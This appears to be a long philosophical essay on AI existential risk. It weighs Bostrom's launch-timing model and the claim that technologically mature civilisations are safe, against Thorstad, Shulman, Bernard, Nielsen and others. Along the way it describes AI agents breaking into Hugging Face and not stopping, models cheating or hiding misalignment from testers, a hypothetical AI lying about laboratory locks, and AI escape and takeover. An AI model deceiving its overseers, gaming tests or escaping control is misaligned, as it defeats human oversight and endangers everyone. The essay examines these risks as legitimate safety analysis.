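Suppose the risk today is 50 per cent and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Then r is about 0.105, the expression in brackets is about 2.68, and the best time to launch is 9.4 years from now. About a fifth of the people alive today would have died by then, and the launch would still have about a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone still alive. Even so, life expectancy would be about 910 years, compared with 700 with an immediate launch.

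Once the risk has fallen to 19 per cent, there is nothing more to gain by waiting, even though research is still making progress. Another year of research would reduce the risk by about 2 percentage points. In the same year 2.5 per cent of people would die of ordinary causes, and about four-fifths of them would have survived a launch, so the loss from waiting is also about 2 per cent. The starting risk doesn't affect this comparison. If the risk began at 80 per cent, people should wait 13.8 years instead of 9.4, but they should still launch when it reached 19 per cent.

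How long people should wait before launching depends heavily on how fast research reduces the risk. If the initial risk of killing everyone were 50 per cent and research halved the remaining risk every year, they should wait 3.9 years and launch with a risk of about 3 per cent. But if research removed only 1 per cent of the remaining risk each year, they should launch immediately, despite the 50 per cent risk, because more people would die waiting than the research would save.

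In a later version, Bostrom lets the speed of research change. He expects very rapid progress for a few weeks or months after the first system capable of AGI exists, because researchers can then study the system itself and use its help. Progress might stay fairly fast for about another year, until the easier problems run out. Under these assumptions, the best policy is often to reach that capability quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment.

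Under this plan, people deliberately build a capable AI before they know how to make it safe. Clark, in *Import AI 445*, a newsletter on AI research, says critics might compare this to catching a falling knife, since people would have to time the pause exactly right. The AI might also escape during the pause, a risk the model leaves out by assuming that AI can only cause a catastrophe at launch. Bostrom does imagine researchers keeping the system in a restricted environment and increasing its capabilities slowly. If that failed, Birch's makers might lose control of their AI a few months before they would have learned how to align it.

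### What the model implies about maturity

Bostrom treats the risk of launching a superintelligence separately from the benefits of a successful launch. A superintelligence might have all the skill needed to cure ageing and still kill everyone, and in his model only research and time make this less likely. He evidently doesn't think capability guarantees good behaviour.

The model has no variable for maturity, so it doesn't show that he now uses the narrow reading. People who hold any of the three readings could accept every equation in it. Someone who favours the outcome reading could say that only successful launches lead to maturity, while someone who favours the narrow reading could say that some failed launches do too. A failed launch kills everyone counted in the calculation, so the result is the same whether the AI leaves behind an empty planet or a civilisation that calculates pi.

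A "successful" launch doesn't have to be an aligned one either. The risk in the model is the risk of human extinction, and Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. He even suggests that, on the paper's assumptions, the highest tolerable probability of misalignment could plausibly be 100 per cent. Suppose Birch's AI kept its makers alive and healthy for an average of 1,400 years, perhaps because that took almost none of its resources, and used the rest to calculate pi. This would be a success in the model, although Bostrom would presumably think that most of humanity's potential had been wasted.

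After a successful launch, the model includes no further risk from AI. The new death rate is constant and comes from present-day statistics for people in their early twenties, who die mostly from external causes. These assumptions resemble the safety-at-maturity claim, but Bostrom makes them to keep the model manageable, doesn't argue for them in the paper, and applies them only after the launch has gone well. A defender of the claim therefore can't use the paper to show that advanced technology alone makes a civilisation safe.

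### The objection about future people

The main objection to Bostrom's paper is that it leaves out too much of what people care about. In a comment on an online version, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit pointed out that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. He thought the calculation treated such preferences as irrelevant. He also predicted that people would quote the paper to argue for faster AI development, despite its caveats.

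Bostrom replied that he would not call this moral perspective correct, or endorse it all things considered. He thought it might be one part of a more plausible view, and that when ethics is complicated it helps to study the parts separately. He said that concern for one's children is a reason to wait, while concern for one's parents is a reason to hurry. He agreed that a wish for the world not to end belongs in a different analysis that aims to minimise existential risk. He had planned to include that analysis but left it out because the paper was already long.

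That is a reasonable defence of the paper as a partial study, but the missing part changes the answer considerably. Another commenter recalculated the launch date for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. If the starting risk is 20 per cent and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, selfish people should launch after about eight months, when the risk is about 19 per cent. The more generous people would wait 11 years, when the risk would be about 6 per cent, and could still expect to live for roughly 1,000 years. Bostrom himself had earlier found that even very long delays can be worthwhile in principle if they reduce existential risk and future generations count.

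Haggstrom also complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent, because Haggstrom thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom told Kulveit that we can analyse the consequences of a choice for different interests and values regardless of who ought to make it. Bostrom is right about that, but the analogy with surgery is still a little misleading, because a surgeon normally needs the patient's permission.

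### Evidence from current models

The model assumes steady progress in safety research, but alignment does not always keep up with capability. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had the skill to carry out the attack, but their training had not reliably taught them to stop once they recognised that nobody had intended the attack. So a company can build a capable system before it knows how to make that system behave well enough.

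One incident can't show how common the problem is, so it would help to compare many models. Suppose testers gave the same tasks to AI agents from several companies, and one of the most capable models rarely cheated while a weaker one cheated in most of its runs. That would suggest that greater capability does not make cheating unavoidable.

A company might also build a model before learning how to align it, find in its own tests that the model deceives people, and still be able to cancel the release.

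Bostrom would approve of using test results to decide when to launch. The most elaborate version of his timing model includes safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its actual risk of causing a catastrophe. These tests are good at exposing terrible systems but poor at distinguishing between fairly dangerous ones. If the risk stayed the same between tests, a system with a 10 per cent risk would pass three in a row about 73 per cent of the time, and one with a 20 per cent risk about 51 per cent of the time.

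Real tests could be even less informative. Haggstrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might understand its situation well enough to hide its misalignment, or even its intelligence. He points to growing evidence, some of it from Anthropic's research, that present-day systems are starting to develop this kind of awareness. Birch's AI would never cheat in a test if it expected a perfect score to get it more computers. Test results show what a model did in particular situations, which is weak evidence of what it would do if nobody could stop it.

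The evidence is an even weaker guide to what a mature civilisation would know. Steam boilers often exploded in the nineteenth century. Counting the explosions could have shown that engineers were building boilers faster than they were learning to make them safe, but not whether a safe boiler was possible. Similarly, how often a model cheats in tests doesn't show whether there is a reliable method of aligning superintelligence.

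Incidents like the break-in are better evidence about the likely order of events. If companies keep building more powerful systems before they can reliably choose those systems' aims, an AI that already has aims of its own may be the first to discover how to do so.

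## Why Bostrom expects little risk after maturity, and what each reason assumes

Bostrom expects little danger after technological maturity, but only for civilisations that reach it in good condition. An AI with the wrong aims could also carry a civilisation to maturity, and his expectation doesn't cover that case. He discusses the risk under subsequent ruination, a catastrophe in which a mature civilisation has good prospects and then permanently loses them. He writes that the chance of this might be low, and "is perhaps extremely low conditional on getting the setup right".

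He wanted the estimate to help calculate how much good it does to prevent extinction now. That depends on how well the civilisation we save is likely to fare later, because saving it does much less good if something else will probably ruin it soon after maturity.

Bostrom expects little risk after technological maturity because of space colonies, fewer undiscovered dangers, superintelligent foresight and, perhaps, global coordination. He did not offer these reasons as an answer to worries about misaligned AI. He thinks the main remaining danger might be an encounter with intelligent outsiders, such as extraterrestrials or beings running our world as a simulation. But an AI that turned against its makers would also be an intelligent adversary, so it is fair to ask how well each reason applies to that case.

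### Space colonies

Once a civilisation has many self-sustaining colonies, a disaster confined to one planet, such as an asteroid impact, cannot destroy it. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, accepts this argument for natural disasters but doubts that it matters much to people who think existential risk is high, because they mostly worry about dangers of human origin. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, puts the risk from nature over the next century at 1 in 10,000 and the total risk at 1 in 6. If colonies removed every natural danger, his total would fall from 16.67 to 16.66 per cent.

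Colonies also work as insurance only if they fail independently. Suppose a civilisation has ten colonies, and the AI that runs each one has a 10 per cent chance of turning against the inhabitants. If the chances are independent, the probability of losing all ten is one in ten billion. If every colony runs a copy of the same AI, which is either trustworthy or not, the probability is still 10 per cent. The civilisation would be tempted to run the same AI everywhere, because software is easy to copy and everyone would want the best.

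A participant in an online discussion of Thorstad's paper, *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils*, makes a similar point. If each group's survival is independent of the others', the chance that all of them die out falls exponentially as the number of groups grows, so most of the risk must come from dangers that strike many groups together. The participant adds that distant parts of humanity will eventually be too far apart to affect one another. This distance would protect a colony from an AI that had not yet reached it, but not from one that travelled with the colonists.

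In Birch there may be no colonists. The AI builds the colonies, which make the calculation of pi very hard to interrupt. The broad reading requires knowing how to choose an AI's aims, but that might not help, since every colony might use the same method and share its hidden flaws. The argument works best on the outcome reading, where the AIs in charge of the colonies have good aims, although the colonies might still endanger one another.

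### Dangerous technologies left to discover

Bostrom's next argument is that once a civilisation has "safely" reached maturity, it has fewer potentially dangerous technologies left to discover. But discovering a technology does not make it less dangerous. Atomic bombs, for example, are still dangerous decades after their invention. Bostrom expects a mature civilisation to have superintelligence, so superintelligence would be one of the dangers it had already discovered.

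The word "safely" therefore matters a great deal. One participant in the online discussion of Thorstad's paper asks whether someone who woke from cryogenic sleep in the 41st century, knowing nothing yet about the new world, would really expect it to be as perilous as the 21st. Another replies that anyone who wakes has already learned that the centuries in between were survivable. Similarly, someone who hears that a civilisation has reached maturity safely learns that no AI ruined it on the way. "Safely" adds this information on the narrow and broad readings, but on the outcome reading "maturity" already implies most of it.

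The argument also fits Bostrom's own definition imperfectly. Under his footnote, a civilisation of superintelligent machines counts as mature as soon as it could quickly invent the remaining technologies. It may therefore still have most of the dangerous ones to invent, and could do so within its first few years of maturity. The argument fits MacAskill's usage better, because there maturity means that people or AIs have already invented all the major technologies.

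Even then, an end to invention would only stop new inventions from changing the risk. A participant in the same discussion suggests that technological growth probably has an upper limit, so existential risk will eventually settle even if it varies randomly until then. This is plausible, but the risk might settle at a high level. If the last important discovery is a cheap way to build a superintelligence with any aims, the civilisation will have to live with that discovery for the rest of its existence.

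### Superintelligent foresight

Bostrom says a mature civilisation would either be superintelligent itself or have superintelligent AIs to advise it, so it could foresee dangers and plan for them. He grants that foresight does not help when no effective action is available, but he expects mature technology to make effective action possible against a great range of dangers.

Birch has plenty of foresight. Its AI will anticipate asteroids, solar flares and rebellions, and protect its computers against them. That lowers the risk to the calculation of pi, but it makes the AI's makers even less likely to regain control.

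If people are still in charge and AIs only advise them, the argument assumes that the advice is honest, which Bostrom does not mention. Suppose that Birch's makers still have the AI locked in a laboratory and ask it whether the locks are good enough. An honest adviser would point out the weak lock, but Birch's AI would say that the locks are excellent. The makers would then be worse off than if they had no adviser, because they might otherwise have had someone else check the locks.

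The makers could ask a second AI to check the first. That would help if the two had different aims and couldn't bargain with each other, but the makers would have to know this already, and it is part of what they were trying to find out. On the broad reading, somebody in the civilisation knows how to build an honest adviser, but whoever built the adviser people listen to may not have used that method. On the outcome reading, an AI in power has good aims and would presumably use its foresight to protect people, though it might still lie to them sometimes if it thought the truth would make them act rashly.

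Another example of Bostrom's shows that an honest and obedient AI could still give people a bad future. He imagines a fully reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wishes for. Everyone might agree on the future that looked best, receive exactly that, and find it dismally flawed. Even an AI as faithful as this genie would use its foresight to protect people from the dangers they had asked it to prevent, but they would also need to ask for advice about their wishes and be willing to take it.

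### Global coordination

Bostrom adds that a civilisation able to coordinate globally is better at preventing ruin. But he infers that a mature civilisation has this ability from its having avoided a flawed realization, and this inference assumes that a mature civilisation without a singleton would degenerate.

Birch has solved global coordination about as thoroughly as any civilisation could, since one AI makes all the decisions. Nobody can start a war or a reckless research project, but nobody can switch off the AI either. Coordination helps people resist an AI only if they achieve it while they still have the power to act, and both the narrow and the broad reading leave that timing unspecified.

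Thorstad is sceptical about unity for another reason. China and India each contain more than 15 per cent of the world's population. Even if a nation with only 5 per cent began to care about everyone instead of just its own citizens, its interest in preventing extinction would grow at most twentyfold. He thinks existential risk would have to fall by a much larger factor. This seems right about motivation, but Bostrom is also thinking of power. A singleton with mature technology could stop a dangerous project anywhere, whereas today's nations often cannot, however much they care. This power makes it even more important who or what runs the singleton.

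### The losses that the estimate leaves out

Bostrom does not apply these four arguments to an AI that already rules, where all four look weak. His low estimate of subsequent ruination excludes a civilisation that matures irreversibly under such an AI, because that outcome is already a flawed realization.

The estimate also excludes some slower disasters. One type of flawed realization, which Bostrom calls ephemeral, starts well but is bound to degenerate. If a flourishing mature civilisation depended on a misaligned AI that would eventually escape, and had no feasible way to prevent this, Bostrom would presumably classify that as a flaw in how it reached maturity, even if the escape was a thousand years away. Subsequent ruination covers only losses that were still avoidable at maturity.

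For the risk to be *extremely* low, the civilisation must also have got the setup right. Later in the paper, Bostrom explains this as putting humanity on a track that will eventually secure most of the resources within reach and put them to nearly the best use. A civilisation on such a track is unlikely to be ruined, but that follows more or less from the definition of a right setup, not from the definition of technological maturity.

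An illustrative calculation shows how much difference the condition makes. Suppose that a mature civilisation has a 0.1 per cent chance of permanent loss if the AIs in power are aligned with good aims, and a 90 per cent chance if they are not. If p is the probability that they are aligned, the total chance of permanent loss is

0.001 × p + 0.9 × (1 − p).

We can also assume that misaligned AIs already rule at maturity and that the damage they do is irreversible, while civilisations with aligned AIs reach maturity with good prospects. The losses then divide between Bostrom's classes as follows.

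| Chance that the AIs in power are aligned | Total chance of permanent loss | Through flawed realization | Through subsequent ruination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45.05% | 45% | 0.05% |
| 80% | 18.08% | 18% | 0.08% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% |

In the first row, a mature civilisation has almost a 50% chance of losing its future, but subsequent ruination accounts for only about one in 900 of those losses. The chance of subsequent ruination rises as alignment becomes more likely, because more civilisations then have good prospects to lose. Someone could accept Bostrom's low estimate and still think that maturity usually ends badly.

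Only the outcome reading lets us go straight to the last row, because it defines maturity to include aligned AIs in power. The narrow reading gives no value for p, so any choice, whether 50 or 99 per cent, needs evidence. On the broad reading, someone might argue that knowing how to align AI raises the chance of doing it from 50 to 80 per cent, but that figure would come from a view about how people and companies behave. To bring the total below 1 per cent, p would have to be about 99 per cent.

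We also shouldn't trust the 0.1 per cent figure too much. Bostrom warns at the start of the same paper that when an analysis gives a catastrophe a tiny probability, a hidden flaw in the analysis is often much more likely than the catastrophe itself. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that our reasons for trusting aligned AIs are mistaken, and that the risk would be 20 per cent if they were. The risk under apparently aligned AIs is then about 1.1 per cent, eleven times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

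Bostrom's argument therefore uses the narrow reading and adds favourable conditions separately. He states all of them except the honesty of the AIs' advice, which he leaves implicit. Anyone who quotes "extremely low" without his qualification about the setup is in effect applying the table's last row to civilisations that may belong in the first.

### Tabarrok's antidotes

Maxwell Tabarrok's essay on Enlightenment values, which assumes that maturity is stable, gives a different reason to expect safety. It starts from Bostrom's comparison of inventions to balls drawn from an urn, where a black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. Tabarrok thinks other inventions can act as antidotes. For example, better vaccines, protective equipment and even altered immune systems might defend people against engineered diseases. If every black ball has an antidote,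 the danger is drawing a black ball before its antidote.

This is why Tabarrok favours wide and rapid progress. Suppose, for example, that the urn holds ten balls, one of them black and one its antidote. If people draw one at a time, the black ball comes out before the antidote half the time. If they draw five at a time, both come out together about 44 per cent of the time, and the black ball comes first only about 28 per cent of the time. If they draw all ten at once, the black ball never comes first. Maturity resembles that last case, since no ball is left in the urn.

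The antidote to a misaligned superintelligence would presumably be a reliable alignment method, and perhaps also knowledge of how to stop reckless projects. Both count as technologies under the wide definition that Tabarrok borrows from Bostrom, so his version of the claim openly relies on something like the broad reading. But the urn model assumes that an antidote works as soon as somebody discovers it, whereas an alignment method works only on AIs whose makers use it.

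Some antidotes are also dangerous. Thorstad gives the example of technology for deflecting asteroids, which could push an asteroid towards Earth as well as away from it. Some people who worry a great deal about existential risk think that research on it would do more harm than good. A general method for choosing an AI's aims carries a similar danger, since someone could use it to give an AI bad aims.

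Tabarrok also argues from stability to antidotes. If maturity is stable, he says, every risky technology must have a later one that disarms it. The inference is fair, but it can't persuade a reader who doubts that maturity is stable, because it assumes that stability. His independent evidence is that black balls seem to be extremely rare, at most about one invention in 500 million, while technology is powerful and versatile. This makes it likely that most dangers have some remedy, but it is much weaker evidence of a remedy for misaligned AI, which could work out how to defeat it.

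### The time of perils

Philosophers have debated a claim similar to the one that little risk remains after maturity, though without using the word "maturity". The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", in which a civilisation can destroy itself but has not yet learned to limit its powers. According to the time of perils hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will become low if humanity survives this period.

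Thorstad discusses it because he wants to know whether reducing existential risk today is astronomically valuable. He begins with a simple model in which every century is worth the same amount, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

v × (1 − r) / r.

At a risk of 20 per cent per century, the future is worth only four centuries like ours, compared with 999 at 0.1 per cent. People who think the risk is high and will stay high should therefore expect a short future with relatively little value to save.

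The time of perils hypothesis could restore the value of saving it. Suppose the dangerous period lasts N centuries with risk r in each, and the risk afterwards is s. An action that reduces this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v × (1 − s) / s.

The part before the plus sign is the benefit during the dangerous period, and can never exceed one century's value. The part after it is the benefit of a higher chance of reaching safety.

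Suppose an action reduces a present risk of 20 per cent by a tenth, to 18 per cent. If the peril lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.1 per cent per century, the action is worth about 16 centuries. (Thorstad writes 160, but his formula and table give 16.) If the later risk is instead 1 per cent, the action is worth only 1.6 centuries. If the later risk is 0.1 per cent but the peril lasts twenty centuries, the action is worth less than half a century.

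So the risk has to fall very far, and soon. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the paper, compares a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of this weekend with one who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first should put a lot of effort into surviving the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and may as well enjoy their remaining time. Similarly, if maturity is fifty centuries away and the risk is 20 per cent per century, humanity has about one chance in 70,000 of reaching it, so it hardly matters how safe humanity would be after that.

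Thorstad sees little reason to expect such a fall in risk. The usual explanation for high risk today is that technology has become so powerful, and future technology will be more powerful still. The opposing argument he takes most seriously is Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, in which richer societies have more to lose, gain less from extra consumption and so spend more on safety. But the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas Thorstad's opponents mostly fear new technology, and it reaches its hopeful result only if societies spend their resources optimally. Birch would be a bad test of the model anyway, because its AI will spend heavily on its own safety but not on anyone else's.

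In 2022 Thorstad called the time of perils hypothesis probably false, but in the later version of his paper he says only that it is not well supported. The argument that matters most here is that AI will end the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of one entity that can manage the risks. Thorstad understandably sets this argument aside in both versions because it raises too many questions for a single paper.

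### Replies to Thorstad

Some of Thorstad's critics object to the assumption that later risk stays constant. In the online discussion of his paper, one of them notes that even a risk of 0.01 per cent per century makes survival for ten billion years practically impossible, and finds this absurd. The critic argues that engineers routinely make aeroplanes and rockets far less likely to fail, so a civilisation trying to survive should be able to greatly reduce its own risk too. Thorstad answers that a lasting chance of survival generally requires the risk to keep falling fast enough, and that his critics should say what would make it do so.

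The requirement is less demanding than it may sound. If the risk in the first safe century is 0.1 per cent and it halves every century after that, the total risk for all time is about 0.2 per cent. But Thorstad is right to ask what would make the risk keep falling. Better engineering might repeatedly halve the risk from asteroids or accidents, but it is less obvious why it would do the same for the risk from a hostile superintelligence, which would have the same engineering.

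Other replies don't require us to be sure that the risk will fall. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* accepts that even a 0.001 per cent risk per thousand years would leave almost no chance of lasting a billion years, but argues that we should give some non-trivial probability to reaching a state of approximately zero risk. *Extinction risk and longtermism* adds that, even if the risk is constant, it may be much lower than the 0.1 per cent per year that some economists use. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks that figure is at least ten times too high.

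Uncertainty about the yearly risk raises the chance of a long future. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1 per cent or 0.01 per cent per year. The chance of surviving 10,000 years is then about 18 per cent, almost all of it from the case where the risk is 0.01 per cent. Similarly, a small probability of lasting safety can make the expected future very long.

That may be enough to justify work on existential risk, but it does not support the claim that humanity will be safe at maturity. Someone with an even chance of dying tomorrow or living for a billion years has a long life expectancy but is not safe. Rendall, though a critic of Thorstad, suspects in *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024) that humanity won't last without "a real game-changer". AI is the candidate most often proposed.

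### Shulman and Bernard on aligned AI

Carl Shulman thinks the rate of existential catastrophe will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. His reasons in *Comment on 'The discount rate is not zero'* (2022) include wealth and technology that would protect people from natural disasters, cheap detection and sterilisation against diseases, local production that could recover from disruption, space colonies, and treaties that AI police could enforce for billions of years.

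Hardly any of these would stop a misaligned superintelligence. AI police might, but only if they were trustworthy. Shulman's list also includes "Aligned AI blocks threats from misaligned AI". This requires more than knowing how to align AI, because aligned AIs must also exist and be strong enough to win. That is close to the condition in the outcome reading, but Shulman gives it as one of his reasons and does not include it in the definition of an advanced civilisation.

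Bostrom's claim is also weaker than the safety-at-maturity claim. He thinks humanity has a better than even chance of reaching such a robust state, and points out that this makes its life expectancy almost as long, on a logarithmic scale, as certainty would. For example, a 50% chance of surviving for a billion years gives a life expectancy of at least 500 million years. But the chance of disaster could still be very large, as the first row of the table shows.

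Bernard (2023) states the case most carefully, in *Charting the precipice*, a report for the research group Rethink Priorities. He examines the view, which he says is fairly common among people concerned with AI, that existential risk is high mainly because of misaligned AI and will fall drastically if people build aligned AI and use it properly. He makes that condition explicit throughout and divides the case into 18 premises. He thinks many of them are plausibly necessary, but accepts that people could reasonably dispute some.

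Five of them concern what happens after the first aligned AI arrives. It must be capable enough to deal with all the other existential risks, prevent anyone's misaligned AI from becoming a threat, and stay aligned indefinitely. No bad actor may ever control an AI that simply does what its developers want. And humans or AIs must think of every fatal danger in time. Bernard notes that these requirements can conflict. For instance, people might have to make an AI less capable to keep it aligned, and it might then be too weak to deal with the other risks.

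If each of the five had an independent 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true would be about 59 per cent. This figure is only illustrative, and the chances are surely not independent, because an AI able to defeat every misaligned rival would probably also be good at spotting unfamiliar dangers. Almost any prediction also looks very unlikely if it is divided into enough steps. Bernard does a similar calculation for all 18 premises, giving each an even chance, and gets 0.00038 per cent, but he warns readers not to take it seriously.

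One claim in Bernard's summary of the common view is true by definition if "aligned" means aligned with humanity's good: "By definition, aligned AI will not itself be a threat to humanity". He needs a separate premise about bad actors because "aligned" also has a weaker sense, which covers an AI that faithfully serves its developers but could be a serious threat to everybody else.

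## Dangers that remain when AI can be aligned

Suppose that everyone in Alder owns the fifty-page manual for giving an AI whatever aims its makers choose, and that the method never fails. This is more than the broad reading requires, since on that reading a civilisation can be mature even if only one member knows the method. Nobody in Alder will build an AI like Birch's by mistake, but people can still do great harm with AIs that work as intended.

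### Obedient AI in harmful hands

In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the power superintelligence would give to whoever wields it, human or machine, is a more basic danger than loss of human control, the focus of much of the debate. One of his examples is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, whose leaders tried to bring about an apocalypse. According to one historian, police found that the cult had enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. Its attacks killed dozens, far fewer than its leaders wanted, but an obedient superintelligence could have supplied the competence they lacked.

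AI companies train their models to refuse requests from people like this, but Nielsen thinks such safeguards are unstable, partly because they are cheap to remove. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of further training made an openly available model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent. The cult in Alder wouldn't need to remove any safeguards, because it could follow the manual and build an AI with the same apocalyptic goal as its leaders.

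The reply Nielsen takes most seriously is that everyone else would have superintelligence too. Governments could control laboratory equipment, screen orders for genetic material and use their own AIs to find the cult before it acted. Nielsen expects this to work at first but doubts that it will keep working, because new capabilities may arrive faster than institutions can adapt, and nothing guarantees that defence is as easy as attack. He concedes to the optimists that someone in 5000 BCE who learned that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power would probably have predicted ruin and been wrong, because law and government improved as well.

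Alder could keep superintelligence away from cults by letting only a few trusted people have it, but everyone else would then depend on those few. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* argues that superintelligence leads to concentrated power even without such a rule, because human labour soon becomes worthless and whoever can spend the most on running AIs has the greatest cognitive abilities. A ruler with obedient AIs could oppress people without anyone's cooperation, whereas a king needed soldiers and tax collectors, who could refuse.

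Even if the first rulers were decent, a later one might not be. If each new ruler has a 95 per cent chance of being decent, the chance of fifty decent rulers in a row is only about 8 per cent.

However, an aligned AI need not obey its owner in everything. A commenter on *On owning galaxies* thinks future AIs may follow a written specification, as current ones do, and that a company would not simply tell its AI to follow every order from the chief executive. This is probably the best reply to the worry about tyranny. Alder's people could use the manual to build AIs that refuse to help anyone, including their makers, seize power. But someone could just as easily use the manual to build AIs without that rule, and whoever writes the next version of the specification could delete it.

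### Asking for the wrong future

Even if nobody in Alder were malicious and everyone agreed on what to ask for, they could still choose a dismal future because it looked like the best one. The people who meet Bostrom's reliable genie are in the same position.

This mistake is about values, so more skill at carrying out wishes would not correct it. Most free Romans would presumably have asked for a future with slaves in it, and a faithful superintelligence could have given them one that lasted for millions of years. We may have blind spots too. Bostrom gives the example of a future with vast numbers of very happy minds that lacks some other crucial ingredient. If people didn't know about that ingredient, they would not ask for it, and they might not notice its absence afterwards.

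The obvious remedy is to postpone any irreversible wish. Bostrom recommends preserving and improving our ability to recognise what is valuable, and he thinks a civilisation at maturity could take its time. He calls even a delay of several million years "brief". If the useful future lasts ten billion years, a million years of reflection takes up one ten-thousandth of it. Alder's people could ask their AIs to keep them safe, help them think and do nothing irreversible in the meantime.

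That seems much wiser than asking for a finished utopia, but it is still a wish, and people could get it wrong. They would have to decide who takes part in the reflection and how to tell good arguments from manipulation by a very persuasive machine. Everyone would also have to wait, because one impatient group with its own superintelligence could begin reshaping the solar system while the others were still thinking.

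### Loyal AIs on opposite sides

If Alder contains many groups with different aims, each can have an AI that serves it faithfully. Nielsen expects conflict in that case unless one organisation comes to dominate the rest or government improves a great deal. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a proposal by an alignment researcher, likewise predicts a frightening period around the arrival of superintelligence "even if we fully solve the alignment problem". If many people have powerful AIs, small groups could carry out major acts of bioterrorism. If only a few do, a country falling behind might start a nuclear war to stop an enemy from gaining a decisive advantage.

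Conflict can be wasteful even without violence. Suppose two powers can each send a probe to a distant group of stars that holds 100 units of usable energy. Sending a probe at ordinary speed uses 5 units, and sending one as fast as possible uses 40. If both powers send ordinary probes, they split the stars and gain 45 units each. If only one races, it takes everything and gains 60, while the other loses 5. If both race, they split the stars again but gain only 10 each. Each power does better by racing whatever the other does, so two loyal AIs might both recommend it, and together the powers would lose 70 of the 90 units they could have had.

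Forethought describes such a race as a danger of unregulated space settlement. Its researchers admit that nobody knows how much energy the race would waste. They also worry that it would favour settlers who care only about acquiring and consuming resources.

Bostrom thinks wars between great powers would probably not go on forever, because a treaty or a conquest would eventually end them. Conquest could still end badly, since the winner might have terrible aims. But knowing how to align AI could make treaties far easier. Two countries that don't trust each other could jointly build an AI whose only aim is to enforce their agreement.

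Under the night-watchman proposal, the leading powers would build a superintelligence that prevents invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the construction of rival superintelligences it could not control, and otherwise leaves countries to govern themselves. They would first negotiate its duties, then make its training open enough for every side to check that it had those duties and no secret loyalties. The major powers of the time could later agree to amend its duties or retire it.

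This requires proving to a suspicious rival which aim you have given an AI, and the method for doing so may not be in Alder's manual. A country might be able to give an AI exactly the aim it wants and still have no way of proving this to a rival without revealing its military secrets.

One commenter on the proposal doubts that commitment is the main obstacle. The commenter argues that countries could already make very strong commitments, for example by agreeing to attack anyone who breaks a rule, but they don't know what they want to commit to. Another commenter points out that war is currently the last resort when negotiations fail. If an AI abolished war, the outcome of every later dispute would depend on what replaced it as the last resort, and countries might refuse to sign until they had settled that. They could perhaps fall back on existing property rights on Earth, but nobody yet owns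 the distant galaxies.

### When attack is easier than defence

Countries that want peace can still be ruined if technology makes destruction easy. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) considers what would have happened if people could make a nuclear bomb by passing electricity through a metal object between two sheets of glass. Governments could not have removed all the glass, metal and batteries, and the method would have leaked or other physicists would have rediscovered it. A nuclear bomb actually needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, but nobody knew this in advance.

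The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is his name for a world with three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing even the most serious crimes.
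- No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, especially where national security is at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of recognisably human motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. The hypothesis therefore covers disasters that humanity could recover from, though he mentions a version restricted to existential catastrophe. He thinks it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

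Alder would remain in this condition even with the manual. The manual doesn't cover policing or treaties, and it lets people with every kind of motive have AIs that share those motives. Each kind of vulnerability that Bostrom describes could still exist in a world of obedient AIs.

| What makes the world vulnerable | Bostrom's example | Why obedient AI may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Mass destruction becomes easy | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Destructive people have obedient AIs too |
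| Powerful states gain by striking first | A nuclear attack that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate | Each AI serves its own state |
| Many people profit from slightly harmful acts | Global warming several times worse than ours | Each AI helps its owner to profit |
| A technology carries a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | A loyal AI can still make a mistake |

Experts can overlook the dangers of an experiment. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, American scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. A superintelligence would make fewer such errors, but it would also try much stranger experiments.

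Changing people's motives would help less than we might expect. Bostrom thinks that more than one person in a million plausibly belongs to the group that nothing would deter, which is over 8,000 people worldwide. Suppose there are 10,000, and that a new weapon devastates civilisation if enough of them use it. Suppose also that the number needed is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 10,000, so that it is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 1,000 and 10,000. Halving the group to 5,000 then lowers the risk by only about 7.5 per cent, because 5,000 people would still be enough in most cases. Bostrom's own rough estimate of the reduction is 5 or 10 per cent.

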